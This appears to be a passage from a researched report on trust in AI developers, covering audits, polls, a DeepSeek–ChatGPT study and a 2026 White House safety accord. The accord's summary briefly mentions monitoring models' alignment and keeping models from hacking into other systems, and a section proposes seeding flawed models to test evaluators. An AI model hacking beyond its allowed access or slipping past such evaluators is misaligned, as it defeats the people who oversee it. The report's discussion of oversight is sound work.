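The starting odds matter as well. To raise the probability that a company is trustworthy from 30 to 95 per cent, a sign has to be about 44 times as common among trustworthy companies as among the others. Even if 90 per cent of trustworthy companies showed it, no more than about 2 per cent of the others could. A public that starts out suspicious of AI developers therefore needs, and can reasonably ask for, much stronger evidence than one that starts out thinking well of them.

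### Can outsiders judge signs at all?

Beckert doubts that people reading signs can work out these ratios. Modern markets produce too many signs, and new ones appear too quickly for anyone to learn what each is worth. Companies know that signs matter and spend more and more on them. Customers know this and grow suspicious, and may alternate between thinking they are being paranoid and thinking they have walked into a trap. Beckert concludes that people usually trust because the other party gives a convincing performance. He compares trust to a tranquilliser, which calms people without removing the uncertainty.

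People often come to trust in this way, but a sign that is only loosely connected to a quality still carries some information about it, as with the ratio of 1.5 in the table. Suspicion is not obviously a better guide. Cook summarises experiments by the Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, in which people who generally trusted others were better at predicting which partners would let them down. Distrustful people tend to avoid dealing with strangers, so they may get less practice at reading them. These were experiments with individuals, however, and a company that employs professionals to manage its image is harder to read.

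Checking also limits copying. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) presents a model in which the amount of mimicry depends on how hard people try to detect it, and their efforts depend in turn on how much mimicry there is. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry may be quite rare even where the stakes are as high as in genocide. Surprisingly, the rate of mimicry in the model depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics stand to gain.

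Suppose that investigating a company with a seal costs a government department £1 million. If the company is an impostor, the investigation has a 50 per cent chance of exposing it, which saves £40 million. Investigating pays for itself if more than 5 per cent of the companies with the seal are impostors, since 0.05 × 0.5 × £40 million is £1 million. Departments investigate when the share is higher, which drives impostors out, and stop when it is lower, which lets them return. The share therefore settles at about 5 per cent, a figure that does not depend on the impostors' profits.

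Checks on AI developers keep impostors rare only if two conditions hold. First, the penalty for exposure must be large enough that constant checking would deter impostors, which is doubtful if a company stands to earn tens of billions and risks only having to apologize. Second, the people who check must bear the loss if they miss an impostor. A department that expects another department to have checked will investigate less, so impostors will be more common.

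### Guardians and the people who guard them

Most people cannot investigate the parties they rely on, so they leave the task to what Shapiro called *guardians of trust*, such as auditors, regulators and professional bodies. She argued that people need guardians when they have no personal tie to the other party, deal with it rarely while it deals with thousands, or cannot judge its work. They also need guardians when the other party already holds their property, or when nobody can undo the result. Most of these conditions apply to the public's dealings with AI developers. For example, nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen once a model has supplied them.

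People who can protect themselves do so by dealing with people they know, writing contracts or spreading their risks. Guardians take similar precautions on behalf of everyone else, and Shapiro described five kinds of control they use.

| Control | What guardians do | An example from Shapiro | A possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural norms | Prescribe how to act where they cannot prescribe the result | Directors must look into a company's worth before agreeing to sell it | A duty to run certain tests before releasing a model |
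| Structural constraints | Arrange jobs so that cheating is difficult | Firms separate functions and rotate staff | Testers who do not report to the managers selling the model |
| Selection | Decide who may hold a position of trust | Operators of nuclear power plants need clearance | A licence to train the most powerful models |
| Policing | Watch, investigate and punish | Inspectors make surprise visits | Outside evaluators with access to a company's records |
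| Insurance | Compensate people when the other controls fail | A public fund protects bank depositors | Compulsory insurance against damage a model causes |

Shapiro pointed out that procedural norms leave plenty of room for bad decisions by people who follow them. In one of her examples, the Delaware Supreme Court held a company's directors liable because they had approved its sale for $688 million after a single two-hour meeting, apparently without any research. The court would probably have accepted the same decision if the directors had studied it carefully first. An AI developer could likewise run every required test and still make a foolish decision about the results.

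Experts disagreed about whether insurance makes companies careless, because someone else will pay, or more careful, because insurers inspect their customers and demand precautions. The answer probably depends on how well insurers can estimate the risk. They have little evidence for estimating the risk of kinds of AI accidents that have never happened.

Guardians also have the same opportunities to cheat as the parties they watch, because they know more than the people they protect, use their own judgement and work out of sight. Shapiro described swindlers who assured investors that a company with a name like "Fidelity Fiduciary Guaranteed Trust Insurance, Inc." would insure their money. Its logo closely resembled that of the US federal agency that insures bank deposits, but the insurer had no assets, and the swindlers or their associates often ran it. The promise of this extra protection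 persuaded many cautious investors to hand over their money.

When a guardian fails, people usually appoint someone to watch the guardian. That person must be trusted too, and may also fail. Shapiro compared this to throwing good money after bad, because people answer failures of trust "by bestowing even more trust". Suppose an evaluator misses a dangerous flaw in an AI model, and the government then sets up an agency to accredit evaluators. The public now has to trust the agency as well, and may watch the evaluators less closely because it assumes the agency is watching them.

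Extra guardians have drawbacks even when they work well. Rules strict enough to prevent every abuse also prevent much useful work, because people rely on experts for tasks they cannot direct themselves. For example, banning staff from moving between AI companies and regulators reduces favouritism but keeps many people who understand the models out of regulatory jobs.

A second guardian is still worth having if it checks something the first did not. Shapiro noted that overlapping controls sometimes back each other up when one fails, and sometimes depend on each other so closely that one failure brings down the rest. The accrediting agency may find what the evaluators missed if it runs its own tests on a few models, but it will repeat their mistakes if it only reads their reports.

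### Forms without substance

Guardians can be misled even by people who don't intend to deceive them. Meyer and Rowan (1977) pointed out in *Institutionalized Organizations* that an organisation gains support, and protection from accusations of negligence, by adopting the departments, policies and procedures that society expects, whether or not they improve its work. As society comes to take these forms for granted, they become easier to adopt. A company that wants a personnel department can copy an existing one and hire professionals already trained to work in it.

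These forms often get in the way of the work. Dropping them would lose an organisation support and enforcing them would make it less efficient, so many organisations keep them on paper and let actual practice differ. Close inspection would reveal the difference, so managers keep evaluation vague and rely on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing what their job title implies.

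On this view, outsiders may learn little from a developer's safety department, even if everyone who works there is sincere. The seal in the table lost value as untrustworthy companies acquired it, and safety departments and policies lose value in the same way once every developer is expected to have them. When every developer has a safety policy, the likelihood ratio is 1, so having one does not change the odds that a developer is trustworthy, although lacking one would be alarming. Anthropic's filters are a small example of the gap between form and practice.

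Meyer and Rowan's argument concerns many organisations, so it does not follow that any particular formal structure is empty. Formal structures can also change practice over time. A company may set up a safety team for appearances and then find that it has hired people who take the job seriously and complain when managers overrule them.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, doubted that audits usually reveal whether an organisation's formal procedures have any substance. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described how auditing spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. As it spread, auditors looked more at an organisation's own systems for controlling its work and less at the work itself. A university could pass by showing that it had a procedure for monitoring its teaching, even if nobody had watched a lecture.

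Power thought that audits of this kind often produce more comfort than knowledge. They can fail because the organisation keeps them away from its real work, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, or because they make the work worse, when staff neglect what matters to produce records that an auditor can check. It is hard to tell whether an audit has worked, since a good audit and a useless one may both end in a clean report. After a scandal, people tend to blame the particular auditor and ask for more auditing, much as Shapiro found with guardians in general.

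An AI audit would be open to this criticism if it confirmed only that a developer has a written testing procedure and follows it. The important question is whether the tests would detect a dangerous model, and answering it requires examining the tests themselves. METR looked beyond procedure in this way when it reviewed Anthropic's February report and found the support for one rating inadequate. An evaluator that sometimes disagrees with the company in public gives outsiders a reason to take its approval seriously, because they know it can withhold that approval.

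### Are some AI accountability efforts decoys?

A check can also be genuine and still address the wrong problem. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that many attempts to hold AI companies to account are *decoys*, which draw critics, journalists and officials into technical or legal questions while a small group of companies and investors gathers wealth and power. Some decoys are deliberate, but well-meaning critics also create them.

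Vertesi and colleagues discuss five decoys. Three are debates about what AI really is, whether its progress is inevitable and how much it will disrupt work. The other two, safety and regulation, matter most for trust in developers. Vertesi and colleagues argue that talk of safety, particularly about AI that might destroy humanity, presents the companies as best placed to prevent the danger and reassures the public while the companies keep building. Regulation can serve the companies because rules written with the help of large firms may keep out smaller ones. The researchers give the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a new agency to license AI developers.

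Altman's request shows how hard it can be to tell whether a sign of trustworthiness is too burdensome for an untrustworthy company to give. An untrustworthy company would accept the burden of regulation as readily as a trustworthy one if licences protected it enough from competitors to make the burden worthwhile. Even if Altman was entirely sincere, outsiders could not have inferred this from his request.

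Vertesi and colleagues prefer measures aimed at the companies' economic power, such as stronger competition law and higher taxes on capital gains. They argue that the EU's AI Act regulates AI as a product and often leaves firms to assess their own risks, while its Digital Markets Act regulates the conduct of powerful companies that control access to markets.

Trust always concerns something in particular. Cook describes the political scientist Russell Hardin's view that trust has three parts: A trusts B to do X. A test showing that a model will not help with biological weapons is evidence about that danger, but not evidence that the company will treat competitors fairly or use its political influence well. People who draw those conclusions from it are misled, even if the test was excellent.

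This does not show that the test was a distraction. Vertesi and colleagues argue from social theory and do not measure whether work on safety takes attention away from economic power. Some measures, such as allowing a regulator to stop the release of a model, would address both safety and economic power. Their claim is also hard to refute, because they hold that criticism of AI helps the companies as well as enthusiasm for it. They also play down the technology itself, arguing that its lasting effect on society lies in networks of power, not in "an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". That fits poorly with the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating, which would be worrying whoever owned the models. They say they do not wish to denigrate other work on AI and society, and their case is strongest as a warning against treating safety tests as enough to hold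 companies accountable.

### How much can imperfect guardians do?

None of these critics shows that guardians are useless. Shapiro herself asked why people so rarely abuse trust when they have so many opportunities, and she wrote that which control works best is "an empirical question". Passing an imperfect guardian's inspection is still evidence that a company is trustworthy, as long as trustworthy companies are more likely than others to pass.

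Suppose an evaluator passes 90 per cent of trustworthy companies and 30 per cent of the others. A pass has a ratio of 3 and raises the chance that a company is trustworthy from 30 to 56 per cent. If a second evaluator of the same quality makes its mistakes independently, a company that passes both has a 79 per cent chance of being trustworthy. This is the same chance as for a company with the best seal in the table, which only 10 per cent of untrustworthy companies held. But if the second evaluator relies on the first one's report, passing both leaves the chance at 56 per cent.

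These ratios are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. In an industry with hundreds of firms, researchers can compare those that hold a certificate with those that do not. They can also run experiments, as they did in Gujarat, India, where they changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and everyone hopes the worst outcomes never happen, so it would take far too long to learn from experience which signs are reliable.

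It is easier to test the evaluators themselves. A government could build dangerous flaws into some models, mix them with sound ones, and record how often each evaluator finds a flaw and how often it raises a false alarm. This would give the ratio of the two rates for each evaluator, at least for the kinds of flaw the government thought to include. The trials would have to be indistinguishable from ordinary jobs, or the evaluators might work harder on them.

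## Do people trust AI developers, and why do they use the products anyway?

Most Americans say they lack confidence in the companies behind AI, yet about half use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February. It found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But 49 per cent used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, when the question was slightly different, and 24 per cent used them every day. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports that by June ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users faster than any app before it.

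These totals do not show how many people both use chatbots and lack confidence in the companies. The share could be as low as 8 per cent of adults (49 + 59 − 100), and would be about 29 per cent if use and confidence were unrelated. A country can therefore have many users and many sceptics without most people behaving inconsistently.

### What the polls measure

Hardin's point that A trusts B to do X is useful for reading polls, because pollsters vary both B and X. The largest poll is the first *Anthropic Public Record*, which Anthropic (2026) commissioned from YouGov. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from an online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in June 2026. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

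That question is as much about who should have power as about a company's character. Someone could believe Anthropic is careful and honest and still not want a private company to decide such matters for everyone. Anthropic also has a stake in the subject. The result helps its case for mandatory safety testing, which it promoted in the same announcement, though it hardly helps the company's image.

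Other pollsters asked about different parties. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a study with Bentley University, Gallup asked about trust in "businesses", which include any supermarket that uses AI to plan deliveries. A CNN poll, reported by Good Morning America in June, asked whether companies developing AI tools would do what is best for their users. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked about the leaders of AI companies, as did YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) in November. The YouGov question does not specify what the leaders are trusted to do, so one respondent may think of honesty and another of competence.

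Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together several international surveys that include other countries. In one, the polling company Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. In another, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI itself.

| Source | Date of poll | Whom or what people rated | Trusted to do what | Result |
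|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | US companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | US government | Regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or no confidence |
| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | AI companies | Decide how AI is developed and used | 15% trusted them |
| Good Morning America (CNN poll) | Published June 2026 | Companies developing AI tools | Do what is best for users | 69% trusted them "a little" or "not at all" |
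| Gallup | 2026 | Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | Not specified | 74% had little or no trust |
| Stanford HAI (Ipsos) | March–April 2025 | People's own government | Regulate AI responsibly | 54% trusted it across 30 countries, 31% in the US |
| Stanford HAI (Melbourne and KPMG) | 2025 | AI itself | Help with work | 53% of employees trusted it |

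In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while Pew found that 44 per cent trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Averaging the two figures would be meaningless. The change from "responsibly" to "effectively" may matter less than differences in the answer options and in who took part, but the totals don't show which mattered more.

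Surveys can even disagree about which institutions people trust more. Anthropic's respondents trusted AI companies less than the federal government. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found more trust in AI companies than in the federal government, news organisations or Hollywood. But Morning Consult asked whom people trusted to *use* AI responsibly, and respondents rated themselves highest. A person may well think that OpenAI uses AI more competently than a government department does, and still want the department to make the rules.

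Comparisons over time are more reliable when a pollster repeats the same question. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59 per cent of respondents lacked confidence in US companies in both 2024 and 2026. Gallup found that trust in businesses fell from 31 to 27 per cent between 2025 and 2026, but remained slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Trust was therefore low before this year's incidents and shows no sign of a general collapse, although most of these polls were taken too early to capture the full effect of the autumn's news.

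Distrusting a company is also different from disliking it. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Many people still buy cigarettes from tobacco companies they dislike.

### Why use a product from a company one distrusts?

A person can sensibly use ChatGPT and distrust OpenAI, because the confidence she needs depends on how the possible loss compares with the possible gain, as in the betting formula. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that OpenAI is trustworthy. If the harm from a bad recipe would be a tenth of the benefit from a good one, she needs only a 9 per cent chance that OpenAI is trustworthy, so she asks ChatGPT. If a pollster asks whether OpenAI should decide alone which models are safe to release, she may think the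 possible loss is many times the gain, in which case an even chance is far too low and she says no.

Much ordinary use fits this account. In the February survey, 42 per cent of adults used chatbots to search for information and 25 per cent for fun. But 20 per cent used them for medical advice, where a mistake can be serious. Some of those people presumably check the answer with a doctor.

People who fear a terrorist attack planned with a model's help also get no protection from boycotting ChatGPT, and they lose a useful tool.

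Some people use AI products because they are hard to avoid. People can still avoid chatbots, and 51 per cent of US adults do. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* adds that 60 per cent of non-users cite lack of interest. Other kinds of AI are harder to avoid. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another tenth were unsure whether they did. Among employed adults, 38 per cent use chatbots for work, and some of them have little choice.

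Users who distrust one AI developer could switch to another, but this helps only if they trust the other more. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an August poll by CNBC and Generation Lab that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Among respondents, 69 per cent distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, 70 per cent Elon Musk and 71 per cent Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at only 35 per cent. A user with these opinions has little reason to move from ChatGPT to Grok or Meta AI.

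People may use chatbots because they assume that someone else has checked them for safety. Two-thirds of Americans do not express confidence in officials, so they probably aren't relying on the government to have done this. That explanation is more plausible in Singapore, where 81 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in the Ipsos survey. A weaker version could also hold in the United States. Some users may never think about regulators but assume that a product with a billion users would have caused a scandal by now if it were dangerous. The polls measure confidence in regulation, not this assumption. It would be more useful to ask people whether they believe that anybody outside OpenAI tested ChatGPT before its release.

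**Good personal experience** is the explanation with the most support. In the February survey, 30 per cent of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said that they hurt it. Since 49 per cent used chatbots, about six in ten users saw a benefit. People who use AI more are also more hopeful about it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive campaigners, found that 40 per cent of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious and 26 per cent were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who rarely or never used AI, 11 per cent were more hopeful and 58 per cent were more anxious.

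People already enthusiastic about AI are more likely to become frequent users, so the polls cannot show that using AI makes people hopeful. Using chatbots also seems to do little to build trust in AI companies. Chatbot use rose by about 16 points between 2024 and 2026 while lack of confidence in companies did not change, and trust fell most among young adults, who use chatbots more than older people.

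People who use AI often want oversight about as much as everyone else does. Navigator Research found that 62 per cent of frequent users wanted more regulation of AI, against 66 per cent of all respondents. In the poll by Anthropic, about 6 per cent of Americans used AI every day both at work and in private. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did, but 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71 per cent of the public.

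### Do users mistake a service for a friend?

The American security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes two kinds of trust in his essay *AI and Trust* (2023). People trust friends because they know their characters, and they trust strangers and services because laws, reputations and technical safeguards make them behave predictably. Schneier argues that people already confuse the two when they think of a company as a friend, and that AI will make the mistake more common because a chatbot converses like a person. He expects users to confide in it and follow its suggestions as they would a friend's, although it is a service whose owner can profit from the relationship. He concludes that governments should regulate the companies that control AI, because users cannot be expected to keep reminding themselves that they are talking to a service.

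In the February survey, only 10 per cent of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4 per cent for companionship. But Schneier's argument would also apply to people who are not seeking company. Like the user of the travel assistant described by Manzini and colleagues, someone might book a hotel because the chatbot's suggestion sounded thoughtful. She would not report the mistake to a pollster, because she would not know she had made it.

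His argument is compatible with low trust in developers, since a user can be fond of ChatGPT and dislike Sam Altman. It also fits the experiment with AI moral advisers that Everett and colleagues cite, since people who say they distrust an AI may still be influenced by it.

The demand for regulation counts against a strong version of the claim. Even among people who told Navigator Research that they love AI, 57 per cent wanted more regulation of it, which they would be unlikely to want if they saw it as a friend. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 46 per cent of people across 32 countries also said they would trust an AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. The danger Schneier describes is greatest where users cannot see such influence. An experiment could test for this danger by giving people the same recommendation from a friendly chatbot and from a plain search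 page, and comparing how many check it.

### DeepSeek, ChatGPT and trust in the Chinese state

In the United States, people who distrust the government can easily use an American chatbot. National institutions may matter more where users choose between a domestic model and a foreign one. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) compares Chinese users' attitudes toward ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese company's chatbot.

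The study collected 476 online questionnaires between February and April 2025 and kept 405 after removing people who failed an attention check. Participants lived in mainland China and had used at least one Chinese and one international AI product in the previous three months. Each person rated both chatbots by scoring statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements measured *cognitive trust*, the belief that the model is competent and reliable. Others measured *affective trust*, an emotional bond, such as willingness to share one's emotional state with the chatbot. A third group measured trust in the government, its AI policies and the Communist Party.

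DeepSeek scored slightly higher on cognitive trust (3.58 versus 3.50) and clearly higher on affective trust (3.44 versus 3.18). The gaps depended on how much people trusted the state. The table compares people whose institutional trust was one standard deviation below average with people whose institutional trust was one standard deviation above.

| | Low institutional trust | High institutional trust |
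|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.81 |
| Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Affective trust in DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| Affective trust in ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 |

Among people with little trust in the state, the two chatbots scored about the same. Among those with high trust, DeepSeek scored 0.19 points higher on cognitive trust and 0.43 points higher on affective trust. Huang and colleagues also fitted a model that controlled for age, gender and student status. Averaged over both chatbots, each standard deviation increase in institutional trust was associated with 0.17 points more cognitive trust and 0.15 points more affective trust.

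The proposed explanation is that people's trust in institutions shapes how they see a technology. Users who trust the state take DeepSeek's compliance with Chinese rules as a sign of safety, while those who distrust the state turn to ChatGPT for its independence. The figures support only the first half of this. People with low institutional trust did not prefer ChatGPT by any meaningful margin, and they gave it lower scores than people with high institutional trust did. Chinese regulators do not vouch for ChatGPT, so something else must explain why trust in it also rises with trust in the state. Some people may be more trusting in general, or more inclined to agree with questionnaire statements.

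The sample is also unusual. The published averages for students and non-students imply that about two-thirds of participants were students, whose average age was 19. People in mainland China need a workaround such as a VPN to reach ChatGPT, so the study left out anyone put off by the trouble or the risk. DeepSeek had become internationally famous only weeks before the survey began, so national pride may have raised its scores. The questions were about the chatbots, so they do not show what participants thought of DeepSeek or OpenAI as companies.

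A *cross-sectional* survey, which questions people once, cannot show which attitude came first. Trust in the state may lead people to view DeepSeek more favourably, but pride in DeepSeek may equally raise their opinion of the government's AI policies, which was part of the measure of institutional trust. Patriotism or the choice of news sources could produce both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same people before and after an event such as a regulatory scandal, or tell a random half of participants that a regulator had approved the model.

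The pattern does appear elsewhere. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who trust public institutions tend to be more optimistic about governments' use of AI, but that the link is weaker between countries than between individuals. Citizens' trust in the state therefore may not explain a whole country's enthusiasm for AI.

### Whom would people trust to oversee developers?

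Independent experts are the group people most trust to oversee AI. In Anthropic's poll, 43 per cent trusted them to make decisions about AI, more than twice the share that trusted the federal government. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48 per cent included independent experts outside government and the industry. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration came second with 33 per cent. AI companies and an international organisation each had 21 per cent, and 17 per cent trusted nobody on the list.

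People may favor "independent experts" partly because the term doesn't refer to a specific organization with a budget and past mistakes. Those who pick it are describing the kind of overseer they would like, not approving METR or any other actual evaluator. They might reconsider if they learned that evaluators often depend on developers for access to the models.

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, and most doubt that it can do so well. These views are compatible, just as a voter who thinks the police incompetent may still want laws against burglary. Confidence also depends on which party is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government's regulation of AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61. An agency that answered closely to the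 president might therefore gain the trust of one party's supporters and lose that of the other's whenever the presidency changed parties.

Pollsters have asked less directly what would make people trust developers more. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 47 per cent of respondents included holding companies legally liable for harm in their top three answers, 44 per cent included putting safety before growth, and 29 per cent included independent watchdogs with real power. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

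Explanations of how AI works are not among these answers, which is consistent with Knowles and Richards' view that people want enforceable rules more than they want to understand the technology. But people often misjudge what would change their own minds. Many who ask for safety standards would never hear that a company had met them, and a lawsuit that proved liability would publicize the harm as well as the remedy.

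### When is distrust the better response?

Low trust makes it harder for AI companies to sell their products, but it is a problem for the public only if the companies deserve more trust. If 30 out of 100 companies are trustworthy, a person who distrusts all of them is right about 70 of them, while a person who trusts them all is right about only 30 and will probably suffer more from the mistakes.

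Distrust can also be unwarranted, and some of the distrust in these polls probably has little to do with how the companies behave. The overall share without confidence in US companies held steady at 59 per cent between 2024 and 2026, but it rose from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats and fell from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans. A change in how careful the companies are is unlikely to explain both movements. The two parties may care about different things, but part of the change probably reflects the companies' relations with the president.

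Indiscriminate distrust also weakens the incentive to behave well, because a developer that spends heavily on safety is trusted as little as one that does not. Pollsters could test how much the public's trust responds to evidence by showing one group a favourable outside review of a developer, another group a critical one and a third the company's own press release, then asking all three how far they trust the company. If the answers hardly differed, better evidence would do little to help a trustworthy company gain trust.

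Distrust is most useful when it leads people to demand checks. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026, while support for more regulation grew by six points. Users are unlikely to exert the same pressure through the market, since most have good reasons to keep using the products. The 17 per cent who trust nobody on Navigator's list may distrust every possible inspector as much as the developers, in which case even an excellent inspection would give them no reason to change their minds.

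## What do governments go by when they rely on AI developers?

Governments can put pressure on AI developers that individual users can't, but they also depend on these companies in three roles. As a *customer*, a government buys AI for its own departments. As a *supervisor*, it monitors the companies and may restrain or punish them. As a *guarantor*, it tells citizens that they are protected, and citizens blame it if they are not.

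As a customer, a government can learn a lot by trying the product. A minister who drafts letters with Claude for three months will learn whether it drafts letters well, but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen. A supervisor needs tests and company records to find that out. A government acting as guarantor usually has no evidence of its own, so its assurance is only as reliable as its supervisors' knowledge.

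| Arrangement | What the government learns for itself | What it takes on the company's word | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nothing directly | That the promised controls and audits exist and work | No |
| Testing by the British and American institutes | How a model behaves in the institute's own tests | That the tested model is the one on sale, and how the company uses its models internally | No |
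| EU AI Act | Whatever officials find when they demand documents or test a model | That the developer's own risk report is complete, until someone checks | Not beforehand, but it can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards |
| Purchase contract | How the product performs in daily use | How the company trains and safeguards its models | It can only stop buying |

Governments that act as guarantors often also want the industry to grow. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (November 2026), the signatory governments accept a "collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions" and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. In the same passage, they commit to encouraging innovation and the widespread adoption of AI.

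The United States took on all three roles on 29 September 2026. That morning President Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people use federal services, and later that day he signed a safety accord with the heads of six companies. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he told reporters that the accord "really is a form of protection". He said the chatbot could not "in theory" be hacked, but gave no evidence. Sponsors of the chatbot's launch included Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. All three had a stake in the accord's terms.

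### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He signed the accord along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company.

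webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. The accord starts from the principle that each company must answer for the safety of what it builds and should earn the public's trust. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits".

| Layer | What the company promises | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways | The company's staff |
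| Internal checks | To confirm that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems | A team inside the company with the power to do this |
| Outside assessment | To obtain an independent view of whether the controls work as intended | An external auditor or evaluator that the company takes on as a partner |
| Board oversight | To receive reports from everyone above and make sure that problems get fixed | An independent committee of the company's board |

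Banks and listed companies have long used a similar arrangement, and it is sensible. But the law requires much of it for them, and officials can inspect the results. The government has no role in any of the accord's four layers. It neither chooses the auditor nor receives the auditor's report. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set the standards themselves. The government therefore takes the companies' word for everything, including the auditor's independence.

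The auditor's task is also limited to checking whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. Such an audit would probably have caught the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor exchanges, because the company meant those filters to be on. But it could also pass a company whose tests cannot detect a dangerous model, as long as staff ran the tests as planned. Power saw this weakness in audits that examine an organisation's own system of control.

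Few of the promises were new. The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made similar voluntary commitments to Joe Biden's White House. Those included outside testing before release but no board committee, and they too carried no penalty for breaking them.

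Outsiders can therefore learn very little about a company from its signature on the accord. A careless company could sign as easily as a careful one, and all six companies in the talks signed. Differences between them may become visible later, if one publishes its auditor's criticisms and another changes auditors after a bad report.

### Who enforces the accord?

Nobody has a legal duty to enforce the safety accord that Trump signed with six AI companies. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies understood they had to police themselves. He also gave a practical reason for self-policing, that the models are very complex and "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally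 binding' safety commitments*).

Outsiders struggle to inspect AI models, but that is a poor argument for letting companies police themselves, because outsiders will also struggle to notice when a company has inspected its own model badly. The difficulty is a reason to give skilled outsiders more access.

Trump said that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. These officials are senior enough to ask the companies for their auditors' reports, but the accord gives them no right to see any. They are also leading members of one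 party's administration, so public trust in them would probably divide along party lines, as confidence in AI regulation already does.

Existing law may make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. A company that publicly promised an independent audit and never had one done might face the same charge. But Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball points out that he left out the commission.

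Anthropic would face no penalty under the accord for misleading the president about a danger, but it could pay heavily for misleading its shareholders about the same danger. American securities law lets investors sue over important falsehoods in a prospectus, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

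### The case for the accord

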